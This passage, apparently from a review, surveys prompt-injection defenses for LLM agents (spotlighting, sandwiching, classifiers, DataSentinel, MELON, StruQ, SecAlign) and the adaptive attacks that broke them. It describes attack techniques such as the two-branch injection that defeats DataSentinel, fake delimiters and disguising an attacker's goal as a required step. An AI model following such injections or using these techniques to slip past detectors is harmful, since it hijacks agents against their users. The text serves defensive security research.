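"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" (2024) tells defenders to assume that the system prompt has leaked. It advises against delimiting because an attacker who knows the symbols can write them into the document. Simple datamarking replaces spaces with a marker, so an attacker could get around it with text that contains no spaces. The paper therefore suggests placing the marks at random and choosing a new marker for every request. An attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing a marker of k characters from a set of N, which is about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30.

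However, Hines and colleagues did not run any of these attacks, all of which try to forge or avoid the mark. None would show whether a better-worded instruction can succeed while fully marked. Nasr and colleagues later found that it can, in more than 95 percent of cases. Hines and colleagues were more suspicious of a different defense, which gave the model a few examples of injections and correct responses. It brought the attack success rate below 5 percent, but they distrusted the result because their examples resembled the attacks in their test. The same doubt applies less strongly to the whole study, which used 1,000 variations on one attack and so measured resistance only to that attack.

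Hines and colleagues admit that it was also unclear why spotlighting worked. Google tried a variant that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's text. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this variant works mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an injection, so that the model receives different tokens. If so, the markers work more by garbling known attacks than by showing the model where the text came from, a flaw comparable to that of defensive distillation. This explanation may not apply to the original version of datamarking, which leaves words whole.

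### AgentDojo and prompt sandwiching

A keyword in a summary is a long way from a hijacked agent. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated environments in which an agent can do real damage: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 tasks for users and 27 goals for attackers, and paired every task with every goal in the same environment:

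40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases.

(Later versions have more than 900, according to Hofer and colleagues.)

Each case has a placeholder in the tool results, for example in an email body, and the tester fills it with the attack. A short program then checks the environment to see whether the attack worked. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too.

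AgentDojo reports the attack success rate and the share of tasks the agent completes with and without attacks. All three measures matter. For example, the attack succeeded against Command R+ in only 1 percent of cases, but the model completed only 25 percent of the tasks even without an attack. More capable models were generally easier to hijack, probably because weak agents often fail at the attacker's task as well.

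The first version came with four prewritten attack wordings. On GPT-4o, three of them succeeded in 4 to 6 percent of cases. The fourth, which presents the attacker's goal as an important message from the user, succeeded in about half. It also addresses the model and the user by name, and getting either name wrong cut its success rate by about half. The results of a static test can evidently vary widely with the fixed text it contains. Debenedetti and colleagues also counted a case as broken if any of the four wordings worked, which raised the success rate by about ten percentage points. They called this combination adaptive, although it uses only texts written in advance.

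Debenedetti and colleagues used the important-message attack to test several defenses on GPT-4o. One was prompt sandwiching, from the online guide Learn Prompting. The software repeats the user's request after every tool result, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's. The attack still succeeded in 28 percent of cases. When there was no attack, sandwiching unexpectedly raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 69 to 86 percent. The researchers call sandwiching a reasonable defense against their own attack but unlikely to work against an adaptive one, such as an injected instruction to ignore any later ones.

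The effect of sandwiching also depends heavily on the model. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tested it against hand-written attacks, alongside a defense of their own. Sandwiching lowered the best attack's success rate from 75 to 38 percent on Llama-7B but raised it slightly, from 51 to 55 percent, on the newer Llama3-8B-Instruct.

### Detectors and hidden checks

Detectors, such as PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and one from the security company Protect AI, are small classifiers trained on examples of injections and harmless text. The software running the agent passes each tool result to the detector before the agent reads it, and withholds the text or stops the agent if the detector flags it. Detectors are easy to add to an existing product because the main agent needs no retraining.

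Debenedetti and colleagues ran Protect AI's classifier on AgentDojo and found that it cut the success rate of the important-message attack to about 8 percent. But it also flagged many harmless tool results. Under attack, the agent completed only 21 percent of its tasks, compared with 50 percent without the classifier. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the agent stops whenever the classifier flags anything, including a real attack. The test did not measure how well the classifier handles wording chosen to get past it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that such classifiers learn from a fixed set of injection templates and can miss anything outside it. Carlini and Wagner had found the same weakness in image detectors trained on simple attacks.

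DataSentinel and MELON instead look for an injection's effect on a model. DataSentinel gives a separate model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the untrusted text that follows. If the model follows an instruction in that text instead, the key is missing from its output, and DataSentinel flags the text. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of secret because the defender can replace it at any time.

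The designers of DataSentinel also trained it against an attacker, using a minimax objective. In outline,

min over θ of [ max over a of L(θ, a) ],

where θ stands for the detector's weights, a for the injection and L for the detector's loss, which is high when it makes mistakes. The inner step searches for injections that escape detection, and the outer step adjusts the weights to catch them. Adversarial training for images has the same form, so here an idea from the earlier field had plainly carried over. But the inner maximum is only as good as the search that approximates it, and for text nobody had a search as dependable as projected gradient descent. Nor does an attacker need to learn the key. He and colleagues later got past the check with text that tells the model to complete its usual security steps before doing what the attacker wants.

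MELON runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral one. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize the morning's mail, and the agent makes a tool call to forward the sales figures to an outside address. If it makes the same call in the second run, the user's request cannot have caused it, so MELON treats it as an attack. This comes close to checking whose instruction the agent is following, and it doesn't require a list of suspicious phrases.

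Defenses can look strong when tested on a fixed set of attacks. When He et al. ran AgentDojo's built-in attacks on a small open model, MELON and PIGuard were among the strongest defenses, but attacks adapted to the defenses were far more successful.

### Models trained to ignore injected instructions

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to give language models a separate channel for data, similar to the one that stops SQL injection. Their software marks the instruction and the data with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of these tokens from the data. An attacker can therefore write text that resembles the tokens but cannot insert real ones.

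They then trained the model to respect the boundary. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the rest, they added an instruction from another example to the data part, if there was one, sometimes plainly and sometimes after a fake answer that made the original task look finished. The correct response always answered the original instruction and ignored the added one. Because both instructions came from the same collection, the model couldn't tell them apart by content and had to learn to use their position.

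Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on 208 short examples, each with an injected instruction at the end of the data telling the model to print a fixed phrase. The short texts and final position both help the attacker, so the test was strict in these respects. No hand-written attack succeeded more than 2 percent of the time. They also ran two automatic attacks. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which another language model keeps rewriting the injection, succeeded on 9 percent of examples with Llama and 36 percent with Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to append, succeeded on 58 percent with Llama and 56 percent with Mistral. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

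The paper also has a section on adaptive attacks, in which Chen and colleagues looked for weaknesses in their own design. They tried delimiters that were almost right, with a missing space, a typing error or a word of similar meaning. None succeeded more than 1 percent of the time, which made them far weaker than TAP and GCG, two attacks developed for jailbreaking. The attacks designed for StruQ tested the boundary between instruction and data, the part that StruQ protects best. Some researchers had made a similar mistake when testing their own image defenses. TAP mostly succeeded by fitting the injection to the user's task. Chen and colleagues judged that 68 percent of the injections it produced against StruQ were closely related in meaning to the original instruction.

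SecAlign's designers thought that StruQ's training objective was at fault. StruQ makes the right response y_w more likely by minimizing −log p(y_w | x), where x is the input with its injection. In a classifier with few classes, making the right answer likelier makes the wrong ones less likely. But a language model with V tokens can produce Vᴸ different texts of length L, so raising the probability of one text may do little to lower that of another. SecAlign therefore also trains the model away from the response to the injection, y_l. It minimizes

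−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this training, β is a constant and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two responses grows, measured relative to the old model. The training pairs need no human labeling. The right response answers the original instruction, and the wrong one answers the injected instruction.

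Hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign on two models already trained to follow instructions. Its designers, Chen and colleagues, also tested it with GCG and two other optimizers that had full access to the weights. The best of these attacks succeeded 1 percent of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8 percent on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 27 and 45 percent against StruQ. The researchers took this as a hint that language models might be easier to secure than image classifiers.

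This was a serious test because the attacks ran against the finished model in its own prompt format and were adaptive, meaning they were optimized against the defense. But nobody had redesigned them around SecAlign, and the goal was again to make the model print one phrase. Chen and colleagues also plotted GCG's progress and found that it stalled early, which they read as a sign of robustness. The search could have stalled because the model was robust or because the search was poor, as had happened many times with image defenses, and the plot doesn't establish which explanation is right.

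In July 2025, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (*Meta SecAlign*) applied an improved version of SecAlign to a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They put untrusted text in a separate part of the prompt. During training, they randomly placed injections at the start or end of the data, because SecAlign had been weaker against injections at the start. They used the original model's own answers as the correct responses, to preserve its style and ability. On four collections of fixed attacks, success rates fell from 20–94 percent to 0.2–4.8 percent. They published the model's weights, partly because outsiders cannot run gradient attacks on closed models.

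A 2026 revision of the paper added such an attack, GCG, which succeeded on 47 percent of examples against the 70B model. Against models trained with the older SecAlign recipe, GCG succeeded on 54 percent with the 70B model and 29 percent with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original SecAlign paper had reported at most 8 percent on a model closely related to the smaller one. The difference suggests that the low figure depended a good deal on details of the model or the attack, although the newer test was not an exact replication.

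The revision also shows that a model can have a low attack success rate and still perform poorly on ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, the 70B model with the older recipe had an attack success rate of 0 percent, but completed only 6 percent of its tasks when nobody was attacking. Meta SecAlign allowed 1.9 percent of attacks and completed 85 percent of the tasks. Chen and colleagues say their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

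The table shows early results for the prompting defenses, one detector and the trained models. The figures for sandwiching and Protect AI's classifier come from Debenedetti and colleagues, and the rest come from tests by each defense's own developers. Meta SecAlign's figures are from July 2025.

| Defense | Mechanism | Attacks in the test | Any attack designed for this defense? | Access | Attack success rate |
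|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks or encodes untrusted text | Variations on one keyword attack | No | Black-box | 3.1–8% (datamarking), 0–1.8% (encoding), on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after tool results | AgentDojo's important message | No | Black-box | 28% |
| Protect AI's classifier | Flags suspicious tool results | AgentDojo's important message | No | Black-box | About 8% |
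| StruQ | Reserved delimiters and training on injections | Hand-written attacks, TAP, GCG | Yes, near-copies of its delimiters | White-box for GCG | 0–2% (hand-written), 9–36% (TAP), 56–58% (GCG) |
| SecAlign | Training to prefer the answer to the user | Hand-written attacks, GCG and two other optimizers | No, but optimized on the final model | White-box | 0% (hand-written), 1–8% (best optimizer), on the two Instruct models |
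| Meta SecAlign | Improved SecAlign training on a 70B model | Four collections of fixed attacks | No | No weights or queries needed | 0.2–4.8% |

The rates are not comparable from row to row, because the models and the attackers' goals differ.

### Why fixed attacks became the norm

Fixed attacks cost little to run. Debenedetti and colleagues put the cost of all 629 AgentDojo cases on GPT-4o at about 35 dollars. GCG, which uses a model's gradients to search for an attack, took more than half an hour per example in the SecAlign tests, or over 100 hours for 208 examples. The search needs the model's weights and must be repeated for every new model. SecAlign's designers wanted to compare their defense with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank the user's instructions above those in tool results, but they could not run their gradient-based attacks on it without the weights. They reported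 a 1 percent success rate for a hand-written attack instead.

A shared set of attacks also seemed to allow a fair comparison of defenses, but results were less comparable between papers than they appeared. When every paper uses the same injections, a lower attack success rate seems to mean a better defense, whereas the result of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's effort and skill. Sandwiching allowed 28 percent of attacks in AgentDojo's own evaluation, but when Nasr and colleagues tested sandwiching and spotlighting with the benchmark's static attacks, they measured success rates as low as 1 percent.

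Early tests were weak largely because nobody had a strong automatic attack on text. For images, projected gradient descent was reliable, took little compute and beat anything a person could do by hand. Researchers expected to repeat that success with language models, but according to Nasr and colleagues, the resulting automatic attacks were slow, needed a lot of tuning and regularly lost to skilled people. Many researchers therefore tested their defenses with known injections, a general-purpose optimizer on a modest budget, or both. They can hardly be blamed for lacking a better automatic attack, but they could have tried harder to break their defenses by hand.

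In their paper, AgentDojo's designers call a static set of attacks unsatisfactory, partly because of the 2020 re-test by Tramèr and colleagues. They let users add a new attack by writing a single function, and hoped that others would contribute adaptive ones, but most users seem to have run the attacks that came with it. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) list AgentDojo and seven other benchmarks as static. They also complain that the injected tasks are often trivial, such as printing a fixed phrase or naming the world's longest river, when a real attacker would more likely want to plant a phishing link.

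## Re-tests of prompt injection defenses since 2025

Shortly before 2025, researchers began testing prompt injection defenses with methods that had broken image defenses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, used gradients to optimize injections and tried them on five defenses. The unmodified attack succeeded in most cases. They then adapted it with expectation over transformation, the averaging method that Athalye and colleagues had used on randomized image defenses. The adapted attack did better against defended models than the original had done against undefended ones. From March 2025, several groups made such re-tests their main subject.

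### Eight defenses for agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight fairly simple defenses in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Three were detectors. Four changed what the agent reads by adding a warning, putting delimiters around tool results, repeating the user's request or paraphrasing the untrusted text. The last was a model fine-tuned on failed injections.

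The test used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attempts to hijack agents. In half of the cases the attacker tries to make the agent take one harmful action, such as a payment, and in the other half to make it fetch private data and send it to the attacker. The agents ran on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and the attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the defense.

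The basic attack was GCG, the gradient search that StruQ and SecAlign had faced. It looked for a string that makes the agent's reply begin with a call to the attacker's tool. For detectors, Zhan and colleagues added a second goal and minimized

α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect,

where L_attack is low when the agent starts to obey the injection, L_detect is low when the detector calls the text harmless, and α balances the two. Carlini and Wagner had done much the same in 2017 when they merged an image classifier and its detector into one target. It worked about as well on text. Protect AI's detector had caught 61 percent of the plain injections. It caught 1 percent of the optimized ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10 percent of those aimed at the Llama agent.

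Another detector, a perplexity filter, flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught 65 percent of ordinary GCG strings, which look like gibberish, but only 1 percent of strings from a different optimizer that builds more natural text one token at a time. The filter had the same weakness as the image detector that picked up faint noise on the empty borders of handwritten digits, because each detected a by-product of a particular attack method.

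Paraphrasing resembles the image defenses that clean up a picture before classifying it. The attack first found a string that hijacks the agent, then a second string that makes the paraphraser reproduce the first. This succeeded in 79 percent of cases with Vicuna and 54 percent with Llama, compared with 53 and 8 percent for strings optimized without accounting for the paraphraser.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against every defense. Plain injections had succeeded against the undefended agents 56 percent of the time with Vicuna and 9 percent with Llama, and the best defense had cut Vicuna's rate to 12 percent. Comparing these figures exaggerates the role of adaptation a little, because an optimized string would also do better than a plain injection against an undefended agent. The paraphrasing result is better evidence of that role because it compares two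 optimized attacks on the same defense.

The attack could have been stronger. Zhan and colleagues optimized it only for the agent's first action, so it worked less well when the attacker needed two. Against the defended Vicuna agent, it succeeded on average in 90 percent of the one-action cases and 68 percent of the data thefts, which required two actions. They did not test combinations of defenses or measure how much each defense interferes with ordinary work.

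### Trained models and better searches

SecAlign's designers had seen GCG stall early against their model and took this as a sign of robustness. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) tested whether GCG's search caused the stall. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries 512 single-token changes from that list and keeps the best. Pandya and colleagues compared GCG on 50 examples with a version that picked its candidates at random. Averaged over several starting points, the two did equally well.

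So the gradient, GCG's main attraction, contributed almost nothing to the search, and a stalled search is weak evidence that the model is robust. When gradients were useless against image defenses, the defense had usually caused the problem. Here, text itself is probably part of the cause, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing one word with another is not a tiny change.

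Their remedy recalls the attack that broke defensive distillation, which switched from probabilities to logits. They too gave the search a different quantity to optimize. A language model contains many attention heads, components that decide how much each earlier token should influence the next one. If a model attended only to the attacker's instruction, it would presumably follow it, since it would see no other. The attack therefore minimizes

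Σ over heads h of w_h · (1 − Σ over j in J of A_h[n, j]),

where J is the set of tokens in the attacker's instruction, n is the last position in the text so far, A_h[n, j] is the share of attention that head h gives to token j from there, and w_h is the head's weight. Heads get more weight if small changes in their attention strongly affect the probability of the attacker's phrase, and the least influential three quarters get none. After 350 steps of this, the attack switches to ordinary GCG for another 150.

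The table shows both attacks' success rates against SecAlign on 40 examples, with the same number of steps for each. As in SecAlign's own tests, the goal was to make the model print one fixed phrase.

| Tokens the attacker may optimize | GCG, Llama-3 | Attention attack, Llama-3 | GCG, Mistral | Attention attack, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
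| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

SecAlign's designers had allowed 20 tokens and reported attack success rates of at most 8 percent on Llama and 1 percent on Mistral. Even plain GCG now reached 32.5 percent on Mistral, which had looked safer. The attack's starting point may explain some of the difference, because Pandya and colleagues found that it strongly affected results on a single example. With only 40 examples, each rate could also easily be off by 15 points. They had drawn 50 but dropped 10 for lack of computing resources. The dropped examples were probably the longest, because the attack's memory use grows with the square of the text's length.

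StruQ was less robust. At 20 tokens on Mistral, GCG broke 28 of the 40 examples, and the attention attack then broke 10 of the remaining 12. With the same number of tokens on Llama-3, GCG broke 23 of the 40, and the attention attack then broke 8 of the remaining 17.

Pandya and colleagues want defenders to report results over a range of token budgets, because an email's length has no fixed limit like the ε that bounds changes to an image. They would call a defense strong only if attack success rises slowly as the budget grows. That seems sensible, though their own figures don't isolate the effect of length. The first 20 tokens all came after the attacker's instruction, and every additional token came before it. When five tokens were added on Llama-3, attack success rose from 20 to 57.5 percent, which may be due as much to their position as to the extra length.

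Testing with a fixed phrase was also a problem because a model that has learned not to print it may still obey other injected instructions. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) therefore tested defenses against a wider range of injected tasks. One benchmark used seven standard language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, and the other used multiple-choice exam questions.

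On these two benchmarks, GCG scored 80 and 88 percent against StruQ, and 24 and 72 percent against SecAlign. The score is the model's performance on the attacker's task, so it can include partial credit. Both defenses delete their reserved delimiter tokens from untrusted text, so Jia and colleagues then adapted the attack to use fake delimiters, made from the ordinary tokens whose internal representations are closest to the reserved ones. With these, GCG scored 100 percent against StruQ on both benchmarks, and 46 and 88 percent against SecAlign.

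StruQ's designers had also tried near-copies of their delimiters, with almost no success. That is compatible with the results of Jia and colleagues, whose fake delimiters made a large difference only when combined with an optimizer. Adding them to a hand-written attack raised its score by only 6 points against StruQ and lowered it slightly against SecAlign.

The GCG figures come from just 50 and 25 examples. Some of the lower scores for hand-written attacks, such as 14 percent against SecAlign on the exam questions, may be partly luck. A model that ignores the injection but gets its own question wrong will sometimes pick the letter the attacker wanted, though this cannot explain a score of 88 percent.

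Jia and colleagues also found that both defenses lowered Llama-3's score on standard language tasks, from 65 percent for the original model to 54 percent for the StruQ version and 48 percent for the SecAlign version. The StruQ and SecAlign papers had reported no real loss, but they measured how often each model's answers beat those of an older model, which can hide a decline.

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini to rank its user's instructions above those in tool results, but a hand-written attack succeeded against it 68 and 75 percent of the time. SecAlign's designers had measured 1 percent on the same model with the fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues' notation joins the instruction and the data into a single prompt. If they also sent both as one user message, the model had no ranking to apply, and the test is weak evidence about that defense.

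### A secret that the attacker never learns

Five of the six people behind that re-test had also designed DataSentinel, a detector that asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, but they did not include it in the re-test. Two months later, *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can defeat DataSentinel without knowing the key.

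The key is in the same prompt as the injection, so the injection can tell the model to repeat it. Choudhary and colleagues wrote an injection that tells the model to follow the detector's instruction and stop if that instruction is present, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detector therefore gets the right key back and passes the text to the main model, which never receives the detector's instruction and so carries out the attacker's task.

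The chance that the detector misses such an attack is

ε₁ + ε₂,

where ε₁ is the probability that the detector's model ignores the injection and repeats the key as asked, and ε₂ is the probability that it obeys the injection, which also produces the key. DataSentinel's training makes the model more likely to obey injections. That lowers ε₁, the only error its designers had in mind, and raises ε₂.

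The two-branch attack extracted the key from the detector in about 95 percent of 500 trials, each with a new random key. Choudhary and colleagues then tried seven tasks as the attacker's goal, with 600 test cases for each. The detector caught between 1 and 13 percent of the attacks for six tasks and 53.5 percent for the seventh, summarization, perhaps because its designers had used that task in training. The main models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. The highest share of attacks that both evaded the detector and worked was nearly 89 percent, for sentiment analysis with Claude.

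Choudhary and colleagues also say that DataSentinel's training did not improve robustness. Against the two-branch attack, the untrained detector missed 5 to 12 percent of cases, while the trained one missed 47 to 99 percent. But the untrained detector was useless because it also flagged 79 to 100 percent of clean texts. It caught attacks mainly by flagging nearly everything. Training made the detector work well against ordinary injections, but the trained version fails against the two-branch attack.

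The key satisfied both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a legitimate secret. The design failed anyway because the attacker only had to control a model that had access to the key. Choudhary and colleagues' attack needed no weights, gradients or optimization, but it assumed that the attacker knows the wording of the detector's instruction and controls all of the untrusted text. They argue that hiding the wording would not help for long, since an attacker could write an injection that distinguishes the two situations in other ways.

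### Twelve defenses and one attack loop

Nasr and colleagues, a team with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released the largest of these re-tests in October 2025, and it later appeared at the security conference USENIX Security 2026. They re-tested twelve defenses, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, meant to stop jailbreaks.

All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them by running them on the defended system, selects the most promising and updates its way of proposing new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with four kinds of attacker:

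- A gradient attacker, which was again GCG. They consider such attacks unreliable on text and used this one only against RPO.
- A language model trained by reinforcement learning. It revised its text over five rounds, and successful attempts changed its weights. For each defense, it could read the methods section of the paper that had proposed it.
- An evolutionary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, a second model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the search kept a varied pool of the best. It could query the defended system up to 800 times per case.
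- People, in a public contest.

They chose which attackers to use against each defense by judgment and did not run all four on every defense. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the score only approximates success. At one point, the reinforcement learner got a high score against StruQ by repeating a string many times, since language models tend to echo repetition.

The evolutionary search attacked the defenses for agents on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The table gives its results with two of the models those defenses protected. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's important-message text. The query counts are medians over successful cases only.

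| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Queries needed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
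| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1 percent of fixed attacks in some settings. The search typically broke them by presenting the attacker's goal as a step the user's task requires, such as a check that must come first. Repeating the user's request doesn't help, because the agent already treats the attacker's goal as part of that request. Spotlighting has no close counterpart among the earlier image defenses, because an image classifier has no instructions to distinguish from its data. Reinforcement learning broke RPO, which optimizes a protective prompt against known jailbreaks, in 98 percent of cases, and GCG broke it in 96 percent.

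Models trained to resist attacks did no better. Meta SecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. The reinforcement learner succeeded in every case it tried against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Against StruQ, it mostly used text that imitated a system prompt. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early adversarial training for images, in which networks trained on weak or precomputed attacks failed against stronger ones.

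They themselves compared their detector results with the 2017 study of ten image detectors. The search received the detector's verdict and confidence score along with the agent's output, so it could try to fool the detector and the agent at once. It usually found a polite, businesslike text that mentioned some company procedure, which is hard to flag without also flagging a lot of honest mail. PIGuard resisted best, but Gemini completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks with it in place.

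DataSentinel also failed against the reinforcement learner, which used a different method from the two-branch attack. The learner kept the user's task but redefined its terms, so that a model asked to judge a text's sentiment checked it for spam instead. The model performed the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

The search succeeded against MELON in 76 percent of cases with Llama-3.3-70B, even though it had no information about MELON's second run with a neutral request, because it happened to produce injections that worked only in the real run. When Nasr and colleagues added a full description of MELON to the search, it soon produced injections that stay harmless when the request is for a summary, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

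Carlini and colleagues' rules for image defenses would have ruled out a fixed secret that anyone can look up. Using a fresh neutral request for each run would still not stop some of the successful injections, because they named the user's real task and became active only for that task. Such injections do require the attacker to guess what the user will ask.

The last column of the table suggests that these defenses can help. With GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75 to 47 percent, and PIGuard cut it to 49. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would bring a high success rate against this model too, but they did not test this. The choice of model mattered more than most of the added defenses, since GPT-5 Mini with no defense was harder to hijack than Gemini with any of them except PIGuard. However, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so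 a static test would have given even the undefended model a perfect score.

### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges had one user task and one attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Participants wrote the injected text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or that it might have a defense. Shorter successful texts earned more points.

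Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge, with 265 successful injections against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Only a small share of attempts succeeded, and for some pairings of model and defense the success rate rounds to zero. MELON cut the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1 percent of submissions to 0.4 percent.

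Attacks succeeded more often against some defended agents than against undefended ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 percent of submissions succeeded without spotlighting and 43.7 percent with it. This is weak evidence that spotlighting makes agents more vulnerable, because participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge and had a reason to keep resubmitting shorter versions of a text that already worked.

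Human participants and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defense. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69 percent of them. This comparison favors the people because it compares one run of the search with everyone who tried a given challenge, usually a few hundred participants. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore about as good as a strong individual and clearly worse than a crowd. Repeated runs might have closed some of the gap, because the search's results varied a lot between runs.

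### Whether the attackers were unrealistically strong

These re-tests gave attackers access that few real attackers have. Zhan and colleagues provided the weights of both the agent and the defense. Pandya and colleagues also let the attacker see the entire prompt, including the user's request, and concede that this is often unrealistic. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the agent's output after each attempt, and the detector's score if there was one. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger sees none of this and may get only one try.

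Kerckhoffs's principle requires a claim of robustness to hold against an attacker who knows the design. StruQ and SecAlign had also claimed resistance to white-box optimizers, so Pandya and colleagues stayed within the original threat model when they used one.

Much of the attackers' strength also turned out to be unnecessary. Choudhary and colleagues broke DataSentinel with a text they wrote by hand. Successful searches against Gemini typically needed between 13 and 46 queries, far below the limit of 800. Contest participants succeeded without knowing that there was a defense. Attackers can also rehearse in private against Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard and PIGuard, because all three are free to download. They can check how each version of an attack scores and send only one that passes.

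This is enough to refute the claim that such defenses reduce attacks to near zero. But none of these re-tests measured how often strangers will hijack a company's agent. That rate depends on how well the attackers can guess users' requests, how many attempts they get and whether anyone notices the failed ones.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a defense, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their figures support this for only some detectors. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely on Gemini, and Protect AI's classifier halved its success rate, but each also stopped the agent from doing nearly half of its ordinary work. With PromptGuard or Model Armor, the fixed attack succeeded almost as often as with no defense. Jia and colleagues had found that an earlier version of PromptGuard caught every injection but also flagged 84 to 89 percent of clean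 texts.

A common score for detectors can hide such faults. It measures how often a detector rates an attack as more suspicious than a clean text, regardless of the detector's threshold for flagging text. Attention Tracker, which looks for attention shifting from the user's instruction to an injected one, got a perfect score on the exam questions but still missed 69 percent of attacks. It missed all of the injections that Jia and colleagues optimized against it.

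The re-tests also differ too much to rank the defenses by their results. Attacks on StruQ succeeded about 58 percent of the time with GCG on Llama-3 in one re-test, 80 to 88 percent with GCG on other tasks in another, and 100 percent with reinforcement learning. StruQ's designers had already reported 56 to 58 percent, so the re-tests mostly confirmed a published weakness. For SecAlign and DataSentinel, they overturned the original result.

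### A smaller rise in 2026

In June 2026, He and colleagues repeated the comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks and found a smaller difference. They tested seven defenses on AgentDojo with two small models, and for each defense compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful of six adaptive ones. The average success rate was higher with adaptive attacks, rising from 21.7 to 41.8 percent on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B.

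One reason is that these averages combine defenses that had looked nearly perfect with others that already let many fixed attacks through. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign all started with low attack success rates, and the adaptive attacks raised them to as much as 50 percent against this group. Nasr and colleagues highlighted the largest jumps, such as Meta SecAlign's from 2 to 96 percent. The starting figure was also higher because He and colleagues took the best of several fixed attacks for each defense, while Nasr and colleagues used a single text in their main comparison.

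The attacks were probably weaker as well. One of the six was an evolutionary search with the settings that Nasr and colleagues had used, but it hijacked Qwen3-4B with no defense in only 57.5 percent of cases, while their search had hijacked Llama-3.3-70B with no defense every time. The lower rate does not seem to be due to Qwen3-4B being a weak agent that fails at the attacker's task, since it completed 62 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 57 percent that Nasr and colleagues measured for the larger Llama. Because the attack succeeded only 57.5 percent of the time without a defense, little of the attacks' failure against defended models, where they succeeded 41.8 percent of the time on average, can be credited to the defenses.

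He and colleagues measured the fixed attacks on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so they ran those on only 40, chosen because the model was vulnerable on them. This choice should have made the rise under adaptive attacks look larger, so it cannot account for the small difference. It does make the size of the rise hard to interpret, and with 40 cases, one success changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

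## Which attackers find the failures: gradients, language models and people

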